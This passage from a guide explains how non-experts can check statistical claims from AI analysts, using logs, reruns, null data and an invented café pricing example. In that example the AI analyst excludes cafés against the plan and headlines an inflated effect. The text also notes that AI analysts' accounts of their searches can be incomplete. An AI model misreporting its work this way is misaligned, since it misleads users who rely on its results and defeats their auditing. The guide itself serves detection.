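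On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 failed in the diary task (73%). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own test, in which six of seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on the first eligible model released afterwards. Even hacks picked as the most promising failed at least 60% of the time. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

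The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Only about 24% of valid results in that task crossed the 53% line, so a combination picked at random would have failed on the next model about 76% of the time. Many of the "hacks" were probably small chance fluctuations in 100 labels, which tend not to recur. In the review task, about 12% of all results crossed the line, but 26% of hacks carried over to the next model, so some of the bias did persist. A bias that all the models share would persist more often.

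Waiting for a better model without committing to anything would not work, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one combination. The protocol also does not stop someone from privately registering many procedures and reporting the one that succeeds, though registries have some defences against that.

For the manager, the method has a more basic limit. It protects against choices that exploit one model's quirks, but a new model would still analyze the same webinar list. If the manager searched until a subgroup gave p = 0.03, next month's model would run the same test on the same customers and get p = 0.03 again. The manager's equivalent of testing on an unreleased model would be testing the subgroup result on customers who have not yet had a webinar.

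If nobody made a plan, the reruns on random subsets that Gunsilius and colleagues use to measure selection can sometimes correct a p-value afterwards. The corrected value is

corrected p = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where *a* is how often the analyst picks that analysis when its p-value in the subset is at or below the reported one, and *b* is how often it does so otherwise. If p is 0.03, *a* is 60% and *b* is 25%, the corrected value is 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought false-positive rates close to 5%. However, it covers only the AI analyst's own search, and it is expensive. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it.

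### Which records to keep

A useful record lets someone else see what the AI analyst tried as well as what it reported. It should contain:

- every prompt in order, with the model's name and the date
- the data file exactly as uploaded
- all the code, including scripts the analyst abandoned
- one line for each specification tried, with its choices, estimate and interval
- the reason for dropping any specification, and whether anyone had already seen its result

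The last item is the easiest to leave out and often the most informative. For example, removing three duplicate accounts is routine if someone noticed them while cleaning the data, but it deserves a second look if nobody searched for duplicates until the first result was disappointing.

Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should disclose prompts just as they disclose code and data, because the wording can influence the result. They also suggest testing the record by giving the documented analysis to several new AI analysts and checking whether their estimates agree. If the estimates vary widely, the record is missing a choice that affects the result.

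The manager should ask for the log at the start, because an AI analyst's later account of its search can be incomplete. The manager can then check the log against the code. Wei and colleagues' software compares the number of tests in the plan, the number in the log and the number the code actually ran, and corrects for the largest. If the plan lists one test, the log lists six and the code ran 12, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004.

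A second AI reviewer can do much of this reading. Luo and colleagues' auditor was much more accurate when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper, so they want journals to require both for AI-generated research. The reviewer will probably be most useful with narrow questions, such as "List every place where the code departs from this plan."

The manager can easily copy two features of *ForkSCOPE*. The software rejects any warning that lacks supporting excerpts, so the manager can ask for the line of code behind each complaint. Its display also hides how each choice would change the result, so that reviewers judge the choice on its merits. The manager can do the same by deleting the estimates from the log before asking whether each exclusion was reasonable.

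An AI reviewer is much less dependable at judging whether a claim is causal. Some of the flawed claims in Wei and colleagues' study compared groups that had mostly been scanned at different sites, so differences between scanners could look like differences between people. The four rival methods accepted 79–100% of these claims. The language-model judges among them did so even though they had received figures showing the imbalance.

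### A routine in order of cost

These checks can form a single routine. The costs below are rough estimates for a question about one spreadsheet.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask neutrally, naming the group, outcome, period and comparison | Answers shaped to please the user; a vague estimand | Faults that appear under any wording | Five minutes |
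| 2. Fix the plan | Choices and verdicts made to suit the results | A bad plan; earlier secret runs | Half an hour |
| 3. Get the log and code, and have a second AI compare them with the plan | Unreported attempts; departures from the plan | Choices nobody considered | Half an hour |
| 4. Rerun in new chats | Answers that vary from run to run | Errors that every run shares | An hour for ten runs |
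| 5. Test on null data | An analyst that finds effects in noise | Confounding | One or two hours |
| 6. Ask who chose, when each column was recorded, who is missing and what else changed | Problems that people in the business know about | Causes nobody knows about | An hour to several days |
| 7. Consult an expert | Unsuitable methods; wrong standard errors; better designs | Facts missing from the records; points on which experts disagree | Days, and a fee |

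How many steps to do depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easily the user could reverse it. Steps 1 to 3 and a few minutes on step 6 are enough for a free reminder email. A decision to hire staff or change prices warrants all seven. The steps are ordered by effort rather than importance. A user who already suspects a confounder should go straight to step 6, because rerunning an analysis ten times is of little use if the comparison behind it is unfair.

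### A pricing question

In another invented example, the owner of 40 cafés cuts the price of lunch from $10 to $9.50 in 20 of them at the start of May. At the end of June, the owner wants to know whether to cut it in the other 20.

The owner's first draft of the question is "Can you show how the price cut boosted sales?" The neutral version is "In the 20 cafés with the price cut, how did weekly lunch sales in May and June compare with what they would have been at the old price?"

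The owner plans to compare the change in sales since March and April in the two groups of cafés, and to exclude only cafés that closed for more than a week. Ingredients for a lunch cost $4, so the cut lowers the profit per lunch from $6 to $5.50, and the cafés must sell about 9% more lunches to make up for it (6 ÷ 5.50 = 1.09). The owner will therefore call the cut worthwhile only if the whole 95% interval is above 9%.

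The AI analyst reports that the price cut "drove a 26% increase in lunch sales". The log shows that the planned analysis gave 20%, with an interval of 12% to 28%. The analyst then removed three cafés where sales had fallen, calling them outliers, and put the new figure in the headline. None of the three had closed, so the plan did not allow the exclusion. The owner goes back to the 20% figure, and the weaker claim still passes the verdict rule.

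Ten new chats, each with the same plan, give estimates between 18% and 21%. The owner then shuffles the price-cut labels among the 40 cafés ten times, and the analyst finds no worthwhile effect in any of the shuffled files. Both results so far seem to support the claim.

Next, the owner asks who decided which cafés would get the price cut. The area managers had picked the 20 with the worst sales in March and April, and many of those were on streets closed for roadworks until the end of April. The uploaded file began in March, so the owner looks up the earlier figures.

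| Average lunches per café per week | January–February | March–April | May–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cafés with the price cut | 400 | 320 | 384 |
| 20 other cafés | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Sales in the first group rose 20% from their March–April level but were still 4% below their January–February level. Customers may just have come back when the streets reopened. The 4% is not a reliable estimate of the effect either, because some customers may have found other places to eat during the roadworks.

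The owner now drops the causal claim and keeps only a description: "Lunch sales recovered after the price cut in cafés that had been through a slump, and we can't tell how much the lower price contributed." The plan did not prevent the mistake, because the owner had chosen March and April as the baseline in advance. The reruns and the shuffled files did not reveal it either.

Extending the cut to all 40 cafés would cost around $416,000 a year, at 50 cents on each of about 16,000 lunches a week, so the owner hires an expert. The expert suggests choosing 20 cafés at random to charge the lower price for the next two months, and calculates whether that is long enough to detect a 9% rise. Because those sales have not happened yet, this time the owner can write a plan that nobody could have already tried on the data in secret.

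### What has been tested with non-experts

Nobody has tested the whole routine with non-experts. The evidence on neutral wording, reruns and null data comes from researchers' experiments on AI analysts, while the evidence on written plans covers both AI analysts and professional economists. The test of logs and code used an AI auditor, so it doesn't show that a manager would understand the auditor's warnings or act on them.

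The closest tests with non-experts involved reading data rather than checking claims. Virk and Liu's small survey gives some support to asking for a log of choices, because seeing alternatives helped business users find flaws on some tasks. But in Ambuehl and Thysen's first experiment, guidance on the charts did not improve US adults' choices between causal stories, so help with reading data may achieve less than its designers hope.

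The causal questions in step 6 rely instead on what people know about their own work. When the AI ignored holidays, most of Virk and Liu's participants did not bring up this knowledge unprompted. A direct question such as "What else happened that week?" might have led them to mention it, and an inexpensive experiment could test this.
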